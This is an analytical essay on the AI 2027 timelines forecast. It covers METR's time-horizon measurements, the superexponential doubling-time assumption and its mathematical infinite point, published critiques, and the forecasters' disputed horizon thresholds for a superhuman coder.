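# How the assumption of accelerating growth shaped the AI 2027 timelines forecast

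## The forecast and the measurements it starts from

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and 2030. Its five authors released it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do a growing share of its research. In March 2027 OpenBrain gets an AI that can do all of its coding, and about a year later AI far exceeds the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings, one in which people keep control and one in which the AIs kill nearly everyone. The authors warned in their introduction that "much of this is guesswork".

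*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of several supplements to the story, uses a simulation to estimate when the leading AI company will have the coding AI for internal use. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, also co-wrote the scenario. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time as an intern at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the research organisation whose measurements the simulation extends. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. The simulation assumes no large catastrophes, serious supply disruptions, or deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, so its dates are probably a little early even if its other assumptions hold.

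The year in the title predates the simulation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland recalled that he wrote the first draft of the story in early 2024, and that its timeline was close to what Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, then gave as his median. The timelines supplement came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so it served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. A flaw in the simulation therefore can't explain the year in the title. The simulation is still the authors' most explicit argument for an early date, and the one whose numbers a reader can change.

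### What counts as a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic call an AI a superhuman coder if a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of it for each of the company's human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers could run 15,000 copies. The tasks are the coding tasks of AI research, such as implementing an experiment, in any human researcher's area of expertise. The definition doesn't include "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments to run, although both authors expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a frontier AI company.

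An AI that did every coding job perfectly, but at the speed and price of a human engineer, would not reach this milestone. The simulation first estimates when an AI can do the work at all, then adds time for the work to become fast and cheap. The authors chose this milestone because they expected AI research to accelerate sharply once AI does all the coding. A different supplement covers how fast progress goes after that.

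### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to compare very different AI models on one scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, ranging from a one-second decision to a 30-hour project. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, except for 21 tasks whose length they had to estimate. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure.

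Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to that decline:

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

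Three tasks from METR's collection show how the curve works for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 (with natural logarithms). The model has an 84% chance of fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes people 9 minutes. Its chance is 51% for a 56-minute task of writing a script to convert data from one format to another, and 14% for an eight-hour task of speeding up a trading simulator. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A model's horizon therefore depends on how much reliability is required. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

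The 50% horizons rise from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. In March 2025, two weeks before the scenario came out, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at around 7 months. The current version of the paper gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon has doubled at nearly the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers that if AI can do a task half the time today, it should be able to do it 80% of the time about 14 months later, after two more doublings. The METR paper also notes that the trend may have sped up since 2024, based on only seven frontier models.

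METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, which depends on how well that person knows the code, and this matters for anyone who extends the measurements. When METR gave some of its own coding issues to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times. An "eight-hour task" may therefore take much less time for an engineer who knows the project.

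METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and that outside that range it rises about as METR assumed. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Quick doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could result from how the horizon is measured rather than from faster progress in AI. This doesn't overturn the long trend, which covers a far wider range, but it is a reason to be careful with any short segment of it.

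### Two methods and many random draws

The time-horizon-extension method starts from the best 80% horizon METR had measured by March 2025, 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each author chose a horizon threshold, the 80% horizon at which an AI could do a superhuman coder's work, and the simulation calculates how long the horizon takes to reach that threshold through repeated doublings. The pace can stay constant, slow down, or speed up so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The method then adds some months for speed and cost, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way.

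The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of hard research-engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated past scores and expected AI to reach roughly the level of the best humans on it in 2026. An AI at that level would still lack many abilities that an engineer at an AI company needs, such as working in huge codebases or without an automatic score to check against. They listed these missing abilities as a series of gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress. They added up the months and shortened the total to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland put considerably more weight on this method than on the other.

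For most inputs to both methods, the authors gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The initial doubling time, for example, has an interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The simulation turns each interval into a probability distribution, usually a lognormal one, in which half the central value is as likely as double it. It then draws one value for every input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of dates, some of them decades away because a few draws combine a slow start with a distant threshold.

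### The results of April 2025

The table gives the year in which each forecaster put the median arrival of a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch (three forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
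| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland revised his model outputs a month later, to 2029 and 2030. The April figures show how much the inputs matter. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same method and the same range of dates for RE-Bench, but their medians were four years apart. Most of that difference must come from their estimates of how long the remaining gaps would take to cross.

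Readers have often confused different summaries of these forecasts, such as the most likely year and the median. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability, while the median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is usually later than the most likely year. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives 2026 a 15% chance, 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 10% chance and 2029 a 7% chance, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is an 80% chance that arrival doesn't happen in 2027. The medians in Lifland's April outputs were also later than the most likely years. His time-horizon-extension run had a median of August 2027 and a most likely year of 2026, and his benchmarks-and-gaps run had a median of December 2028 and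 a most likely year of 2027.

An all-things-considered forecast is what a person actually believes after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Lifland's median of 2030 was later than both of his model medians. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he explained that the models might be confused or missing important factors, and that other ways of thinking about the question pointed to later dates. Work on the models also moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's beliefs in opposite directions. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across mental work in general, moved earlier, from 2032 to 2031, between December 2024 and April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved later, from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, he said.

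In a November 2025 note to the web edition of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote that 2027 had been its team's most likely year for AGI at publication, and that the team's medians were somewhat later. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* later compared that year with the central output of a newer model, which made the team's change of mind look larger than it was. The group reasonably objected, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The title also made it likely that readers would take 2027 as the prediction.

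### Data or judgement

Even the later medians are early compared with a simple extension of METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues extended it and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for a 50% horizon of one working month. To justify the scenario's date of March 2027, AI Futures Project argued that if the trend kept speeding up, AIs could by then succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Getting from 15 minutes to even one working year of 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings. These would take until autumn 2032 at METR's 7 months each, or until early 2030 at 4.5 months, Lifland and Jurkovic's central value for the starting pace. To fit into the two years before March 2027, they would have to average less than two months each. AI's help with research can account for some of the extra speed, and the assumption that doublings get shorter on their own can account for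 the rest.

The assumption of accelerating growth was largely a matter of judgement. Lifland told AXRP that he had thought growth should probably accelerate, but he did not know of much empirical support for this and saw that many people disagreed, so he gave accelerating and constant growth similar weight. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the supplement saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They argued that no forecast of this kind can avoid this, because the evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively. That may well be right, but it is still unclear whether the early dates came from the measurements or the judgement. Holding the doubling time constant should move the dates only a little if they came from METR's measurements, but push them back by years if they came from the assumed acceleration.

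## A doubling time that keeps shrinking

The time-horizon-extension method needs a starting horizon, a starting doubling time, and a rule for how the doubling time changes with each doubling. METR measured the starting horizon, but Lifland and Jurkovic chose the doubling time and the rule. The rule deserves the most scrutiny because in almost half of the runs it puts the time horizon on course to become infinite within a few years.

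### The starting pace and the three types of growth

Every run of the simulation starts at exactly 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. In a long critique in June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal pointed out that METR's graph shows a clear margin of error around that value. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that an uncertain start is a plausible idea but would make little difference.

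Lifland and Jurkovic considered three doubling times from METR's work. The long-run figure was 7 months, and the figure for the few models released from 2024 onward was about 3.5 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software, the horizon had doubled about every 2.5 months since late 2023. They settled on about 4.5 months but gave no formula for weighing the three. A plain average would be 4.3 months, so 4.5 looks like a compromise between a long trend with more data behind it and two shorter, faster ones.

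titotal objected to the compromise. A simulation that runs for years needs the long-run pace, and a fast year can be a blip. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has had many stretches above and below its long-run trend. The authors did mean the 4.5 months as a long-term pace, and they added a note saying so to the supplement in December 2025. By then they had slowed down a little themselves: AI Futures Project gave its new central value as 5.5 to 6 months.

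Each run then follows one of three types of growth. In an exponential run, the doubling time stays constant. In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in a subexponential run, 10% more. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% probability, superexponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. These labels describe growth before any help from AI with research. That help speeds up every run, so even an "exponential" run accelerates in calendar time, which the original write-up didn't make clear.

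The table shows how many months each type needs to reach a given horizon, assuming a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and no help from AI. A work-month is 160 hours and a work-year is 2,000.

| Doublings | 80% horizon | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| 10 | 1.6 work-months | 29 | 45 | 72 |
| 15 | 4 work-years | 36 | 68 | 143 |
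| 20 | 131 work-years | 40 | 90 | 258 |
| 30 | 134,000 work-years | 43 | 135 | 740 |

The choice of growth type matters fairly little for horizons up to one working day, but more than anything else in the table for horizons beyond a few work-months. A superexponential run takes 18 months to get from 15 minutes to 8 hours, and later only about 7 months to get from 4 work-years to 134,000 work-years.

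### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential rule in words and gave no equation, but one follows from the sum of a geometric series. Write T0 for the starting doubling time and a for the shrink rate, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The first doubling takes T0, the next takes T0(1 − a), the one after that T0(1 − a)², and so on. The time t that n doublings take is therefore

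t = (T0/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n)

Solving this for n gives the number of doublings after a time t:

n = ln(1 − a t/T0) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon after n doublings is the starting horizon H0 times 2^n, so

H(t) = H0 × (1 − a t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With the published inputs, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which it reaches at t = T0/a, or 45 months. The simulation starts at the beginning of April 2025, so the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. Whenever the time left until then halves, the horizon grows about 96-fold. After 22.5 months it is 24 hours, and after about 34 months it is more than a work-year.

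The formula gives no real value after January 2029, because it then raises a negative number to the power −6.58. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula returned a complex number. The damage is limited, because a run stops extending the horizon once it reaches the horizon threshold. titotal accepted that one could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period, but wanted a good reason for choosing such an odd one.

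A horizon can grow superexponentially forever and still be finite on every date. This would happen if it doubled twice in the first year, three times in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The horizon becomes infinite under the specific rule that each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction. AI Futures Project later defended the infinite point as desirable, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI could do tasks of any length. But it also said that the authors had used a simple function and had not spent much time comparing functions before publication.

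The infinite point, T0/a, depends only on the starting doubling time and the shrink rate. The starting horizon and the horizon threshold affect when a superexponential run reaches the threshold, but they cannot push that date past the infinite point. The next table gives the infinite point for three shrink rates, first with the authors' doubling time and then with METR's long-run figure.

| Shrink rate | Doubling time of 4.5 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
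|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 months (October 2032) | 140 months (December 2036) |
| 0.10 | 45 months (January 2029) | 70 months (February 2031) |
| 0.15 | 30 months (October 2027) | 47 months (February 2029) |

Changing the shrink rate by five percentage points can move the infinite point by nearly four years. Yet the April version fixed it at 0.10 in every superexponential run, although most other inputs had a range. titotal found this hard to excuse for one of the model's most influential numbers. Lifland gave the shrink rate a range in May 2025, which moved his median by only about a month. The effect was small because a range around the same central value leaves roughly as many runs faster as slower, whereas a different central value would have mattered much more.

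Little evidence supports the central shrink rate of 0.10. The text beside a graph in the scenario suggests that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That corresponds to a shrink rate between 0.10 and 0.15, so 0.10 is at least roughly consistent with what the authors believed. AI Futures Project described how Lifland later tested his intuitions more carefully, by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with that from 1 to 4 weeks gave a shrink rate of about 0.07. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 weeks with that from 1 to 4 years gave about 0.30. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, and looked for a better function of similar simplicity but didn't find one.

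### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

If the starting horizon doesn't affect when the horizon becomes infinite, even an extremely short starting horizon should produce early dates. A Reddit user tested this by changing the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and leaving the other settings alone. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon could do no useful work, but the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

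Peter Johnson, another critic of the model, made a similar comparison in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI forecasts. Looking only at the superexponential runs, he compared starting values of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours. The dates barely moved, even though the second value is about a million times the first.

This follows from the formula, in which the early doublings take up nearly all the time and the later ones almost none. To reach a threshold of ten work-years, the central value Lifland used, a horizon of 15 minutes needs about 16 doublings, which take 37 months. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs about 52 doublings, which take 45 months. The 36 extra doublings add only 8 months, whereas at a constant 4.5 months each they would add more than 13 years. By the time the AI that started at 15 nanoseconds reaches a horizon of 15 minutes, its horizon is doubling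 every three days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 15-minute horizon in early 2025, and the forecast assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months at that point.

The peak in 2026 comes well before the infinite point of January 2029 because the simulation varies its inputs. A run with a starting doubling time of 2.5 months reaches its infinite point after 25 months, and AI's help with research brings the date further forward. The lower start does delay the exponential and subexponential runs, some by decades, which moves the median out to 2035. But superexponential runs make up 40 to 45% of the total, and nearly all of them finish early. Johnson argued that they therefore determine the early part of the forecast almost regardless of the other inputs, and nearly determine the median too. He also complained that such a decisive assumption appeared only in a table. Lifland was open to giving it more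 prominence.

Lifland first responded that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 are very different results. Even with that difference, 2035 is a strange median for an AI whose starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter. Another commenter thought it unreasonable to give such an AI a 10% chance of becoming a superhuman coder within a year, and Lifland agreed that this was probably wrong. He explained that the acceleration settings only made sense for the actual 2025 horizon, and that he would have given rapid acceleration a much lower probability if the horizon had been much shorter.

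AI Futures Project later explained more fully that it thinks the ease of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is, and so on its current horizon, rather than on the calendar. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the starting doubling time, so that it has fallen to 4.5 months by the time the AI reaches a 15-minute horizon. On a graph, this slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. With a start of 7.5 minutes, the first doubling should take 5 months, and the rest of the curve shifts 5 months later. With a start of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years, and the AI would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. The 159-year figure means very little, and AI Futures Project said it was unclear what even a one-millisecond horizon would mean. But the forecast now gives a much weaker AI a much later date,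 as it should.

This answers the nanosecond test well. The starting horizon and the starting doubling time belong together, and the test changed one without the other. But the April simulation also allowed this, so a user who tried different horizons would have got misleading results. The same fault weakens the authors' reassurance about measurement error. In the published simulation, halving the starting horizon delays a central superexponential run by less than a month. By their own rule, the delay should be 5 months, although that is still small compared with the width of the forecast.

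If Lifland's threshold were a trillion work-years instead of ten, a central superexponential run would reach it in 45 months instead of 37. Someone who thinks a superhuman coder needs a far longer horizon than Lifland assumed can therefore hardly express that view by raising the threshold in these runs. They would have to change the doubling time, the shrink rate, or the probability of superexponential growth. The sliding rule also implies that earlier doublings took longer. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the doubling just before Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have taken 5 months, the one before that 5.6 months, and the one before that 6.2. This pattern would have to be checked against METR's measurements.

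### Acceleration that starts later

In the April version, a run accelerated from the first day or never. Lifland changed this in May 2025, in an update that he said Johnson had suggested or inspired. A run can now begin with a constant doubling time and accelerate only once the horizon reaches a certain length. The code lists horizons with the probability that acceleration has begun by each one, and a random draw picks the horizon at which it begins. Acceleration starts immediately in 25% of runs, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. Another 10% are subexponential, and nearly all the rest accelerate eventually.

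One horizon on the list is 0.045 work-months, or about 7 hours, and roughly 15% of the runs begin to accelerate there. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon takes about 22 months to get from 15 minutes to 7 hours. The infinite point then lies another 45 months away, in autumn 2030 instead of January 2029. More generally, if acceleration begins at a horizon h, the infinite point comes at

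t = T0 × log₂(h/H0) + T0/a

The result now depends on the starting horizon H0, and each halving of H0 adds one full doubling time. This fixes part of the problem that the nanosecond test exposed, but not in the runs that accelerate from the start. The threshold still has little effect once acceleration is well under way. The change moved Lifland's median for this method back by about five months.

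titotal thought the new mechanism made less sense than the old one. The model now gave acceleration a probability of about 90% in the long run, but in most runs it assumed that growth was still exponential at the horizons of 2025. In those runs, the apparent speed-up in METR's recent data could no longer count as evidence for the curve. What remained was the intuition that long tasks differ less from each other in difficulty than short ones do, and titotal did not see how that justified a constant pace followed by a sudden turn.

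Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is much stronger at long horizons. He thought going from 1 day to 10 days was probably much harder than going from 100 years to 1,000 years, but was less sure that it was harder than going from 1 week to 10 weeks. A delayed start fits that view better than the April rule did. But titotal was still right about the evidence. The update raised the share of Lifland's runs that accelerate at some point from 45% to about 90%, and it moved much of that acceleration to horizons far beyond any that METR had measured, so the measurements of early 2025 could neither support nor contradict it there.

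The sudden start of the acceleration is also hard to reconcile with Lifland's later estimates, which suggest a gradual build-up. In those estimates, the shrink rate rises from about 0.07 for tasks of hours and weeks to about 0.30 for tasks of weeks and years. Lifland said a delayed start was what he had come up with for now, and that it was unclear whether it was exactly the right way to model his view.

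## The time horizon an AI needs to count as a superhuman coder

Lifland put the horizon threshold for a superhuman coder at 10 years of working time (20,000 hours), and Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of working time (240 hours). Lifland's threshold is about 83 times Jurkovic's.

People don't seem to have a time horizon in the sense that AIs do, which makes it hard to use human performance as the threshold, according to *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an early post on the AI Futures Project's blog. A good coder can write long programs as well as short ones, by splitting a big project into stages and regrouping when something fails. The group considered a human lifespan and infinity as possible thresholds, but thought neither was very principled. A better approach would be to work out which skills long projects require and what horizon an AI has once it masters them, but nobody knows how to do this.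 The group said that nobody really knows the right threshold, and that people who have to guess usually say a few months.

### Why 80% reliability

The threshold also needs a success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that a superhuman coder must do as good a job as all of a company's programmers combined. An AI whose skills matched those of METR's human testers and were just as evenly spread would score a little under 50%. METR sets a task's length by averaging the times of the people who succeeded, and the forecast requires the AI to be at least that fast. A person of equal skill would therefore take longer than that on roughly half of all attempts, and would sometimes fail altogether.

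The AIs of early 2025 had much less even skills. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI with a 40% success rate at human speed and cost would reach only 45 to 50% if it had ten times longer. Such an AI might need a success rate of 90% or more to replace a whole workforce. They expected a superhuman coder to be much better at planning and correcting its mistakes, so they lowered the requirement to 80%. They called this figure highly uncertain. One advantage of using it was that METR already reported 80% horizons.

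The simulation keeps the required success rate fixed at 80%, on the grounds that a forecaster who wants more reliability can require a longer horizon instead. This shortcut is reasonable for moderate changes. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so requiring 80% instead of 50% has roughly the same effect as making the threshold five times longer.

The shortcut is less useful for very high reliability. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) wrote that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR can't say how far away that is, since measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Even the 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one. METR fits both with a single two-parameter curve, so an AI that gets better at hard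 tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

### Lifland's ten years

Lifland first considered real work at an AI company, measured by how long tasks take the best engineers when they have strong incentives. He thought an AI that fairly consistently completed tasks that take these engineers 6 months should be able to automate large coding projects. His 80% interval ran from 1 week to 12 years, and he considered a time horizon under a week highly unlikely to be enough.

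He then converted this estimate to METR's scale, which raised it about 20-fold, to 10 years, with an interval of 1 month to 1,200 years. He thought METR's tasks left out difficulties of real projects, most importantly poor feedback. A program scores the result in METR's tasks, whereas an engineer often has to judge whether the work is good. METR's task lengths are also inflated because the people it timed weren't the best engineers, weren't always experts in the field, and knew as little about the code as a new hire.

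METR's own data support raising the threshold somewhat. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the AIs' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. That fits Lifland's decision to account for messiness by raising the threshold and leaving the doubling time unchanged.

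A 20-fold gap between two kinds of work is also quite possible. Kwa noted that AI time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, although coding at an AI company is much more like METR's tasks than visual computer use is. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, asked why AIs with horizons of about an hour hadn't automated more real work. People still write emails, for example, though most take less than an hour. Epoch AI thought that limits in what the systems can do were an important reason, though people may also be underusing AI.

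Other considerations favor a smaller adjustment. The finding that outsiders take 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers comes from jobs that took the maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. Lifland acknowledged that a newcomer has time to learn the code over a project of several months. He also thought that METR's scoring is sometimes unrealistically strict. METR bases its task lengths only on the people who succeeded, so it may underestimate the length of its hardest tasks, where more than half of the attempts often failed. If so, an AI's measured horizon would be too short, and the threshold on METR's scale should be lower.

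Lifland weighed all this by judgement and gave no calculation for the factor of 20. According to AI Futures Project, the upper end of his interval was 1,200 years because he was unsure how well METR's experiments represent real life. He thought an AI might need a horizon that long on METR's scale to have one of a few months on real work.

### Jurkovic's six weeks

Jurkovic gave his threshold on METR's scale, with an 80% interval of 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work-years). He pointed out that METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR scored them the way it scores AIs, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon reached 90 minutes. He thought 10 years was a sensible upper bound, and that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

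The 90-minute figure for the testers' horizon is weak evidence. METR paid its testers for up to 8 hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a horizon of around 8 hours. They called the measured value artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that was more likely to pay. AI Futures Project also dismissed the figure, saying it showed that people won't spend months on fake tasks for limited pay. By January 2026, METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That is about three times the testers' horizon, but Kwa still warned that people can't hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon.

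But Jurkovic's central estimate doesn't depend much on this argument, since 240 hours is 160 times as long as 90 minutes. The estimate is also close to the one-month horizon that METR had used as a benchmark for AI with great economic value. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. An AI that can do month-long tasks could perhaps learn a company's codebase as a new employee does, in which case METR's choice of testers with little context would matter less. However, METR was asking when AI could have large effects on the economy, and an AI could have such effects while still being worse than a company's best engineers at some of their coding work.

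The two forecasters disagreed more than their overlapping intervals suggest. If each interval describes a lognormal distribution, as in the simulation, Jurkovic gave only about a 2% chance that the threshold is 10 years or more, while Lifland gave about a 12% chance that it is 1.5 months or less.

Much of this disagreement is probably about how to convert between METR's scale and real work. The forum exchange *AIs with reliable 1-month time horizons will basically not be time-horizon-limited* shows how easily people mix up the two. It claims that an AI with a reliable one-month horizon would have no time-horizon limits that humans don't share. Another participant asked whether this meant METR's measure or the "True Time Horizon". The reply was that it meant the true one more, but that the claim was also fairly plausible for METR's measure on well-defined AI research tasks. Someone who believes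 that one month of real work is enough could therefore still defend a threshold of years on METR's scale.

### Whether a ten-year horizon has a clear meaning

Nobody can currently measure a time horizon as long as either threshold. METR's collection had grown to about 230 tasks by March 2026, none longer than 30 hours. Jurkovic's threshold is 8 times that length, and Lifland's is more than 600 times. To measure a ten-year horizon the usual way, METR would need many ten-year tasks and people who had completed them.

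It is also unclear what such tasks would be. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that last months involve other people. Kwa gave the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between an AI and a person, so he concluded that "there is no right answer". Different reasonable ways of extending METR's collection to longer tasks could also produce quite different trends.

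The meaning of a success rate also becomes unclear for very long tasks. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a participant asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% or 80% chance of succeeding at year-long tasks. It could mean that the person sometimes needs more than a year, or that they couldn't do some of the tasks even in ten years.

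titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, tried to picture a thousand-year task. It would be one that takes an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with internet access but no help from other people or AI. titotal first thought that an AI able to do this would be superintelligent. Readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to develop, and titotal then settled for "extremely powerful". The correction is fair, but large teams wrote that software in parallel. A time horizon refers to one person's work from start to finish, and nobody has a thousand-year example of that.

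Lifland's ten-year figure can hold up against most of these objections, because he didn't mean it literally. He had a fairly concrete idea of the real work an AI must be able to do, and he guessed that METR's trend line would be at ten years when an AI could do it. But no test could show that guess to be wrong before a superhuman coder exists. A threshold of 240 hours is easier to defend on this point, since METR could at least imagine building tasks that long.

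### What a higher threshold does to the date

The growth curve determines how much the choice of threshold matters. The next table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold on two curves. Both start from the April forecast's central values, a 15-minute time horizon and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table leaves out AI's help with research and all other adjustments.

| Horizon threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
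|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (240 hours) | 9.9 | 44.6 months (December 2028) | 29.2 months (September 2027) |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73.3 months (May 2031) | 36.9 months (April 2028) |

The lower threshold, 240 hours, is 960 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so reaching it takes about 9.9 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is about 45 months. On the superexponential curve, where the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 45 × (1 − 0.9^9.9), or about 29 months.

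Raising the threshold from 240 hours to 10 years, an 83-fold increase, adds 6.4 doublings. These take 29 months with a constant doubling time but only 8 months with a shrinking one. By the time the accelerating curve reaches 240 hours, its doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to 1.6, and it falls to 0.8 on the way to 10 years. titotal found a similar contrast between other curves. METR's long-run trend reaches the two thresholds in 2031 and 2035, while the forecast's superexponential curve, with AI's help included, reaches them in mid-2026 and at the end of 2026.

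Lifland's threshold is therefore much less cautious than it looks. His conversion from 6 months of real work to 10 years on METR's scale was meant to cover everything METR's tasks leave out. It delays the forecast date by 20 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than 5 months if it shrinks. Moving across his whole interval, from 1 month to 1,200 years, adds 62 months with a constant doubling time and only 13 with a shrinking one. Lifland was aware of this effect. Ideally, he would have given very long thresholds more probability in his estimate for real work, but he expected growth to already be "pretty superexponential" when time horizons reached years.

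This also helps explain why two forecasters with such different thresholds both got a median of 2027 from this method. AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters' distributions had similar shapes despite major disagreements about some inputs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for 2027 than it seems.

Lifland raised his threshold mainly because real work has poorer feedback and requires more knowledge of the project. Treating these problems as extra task length assumes that AI will overcome them at the same accelerating pace, with the last few doublings taking less than a month each. If so, a high threshold should add little time to the forecast, because an AI that can handle a few months of work is already close to handling ten years of it. But those doublings could easily take longer, especially if companies find it hard to train AIs on work that no program can score.

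Lifland preferred to estimate such obstacles separately. He said this was why he gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which also uses a lower horizon threshold.

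## Faster AI research and the benchmarks-and-gaps method

The simulated time horizons accelerate both because the doubling time shrinks and because AI helps with AI research. The simulation adds this second effect to every run.

### How the simulation speeds up research

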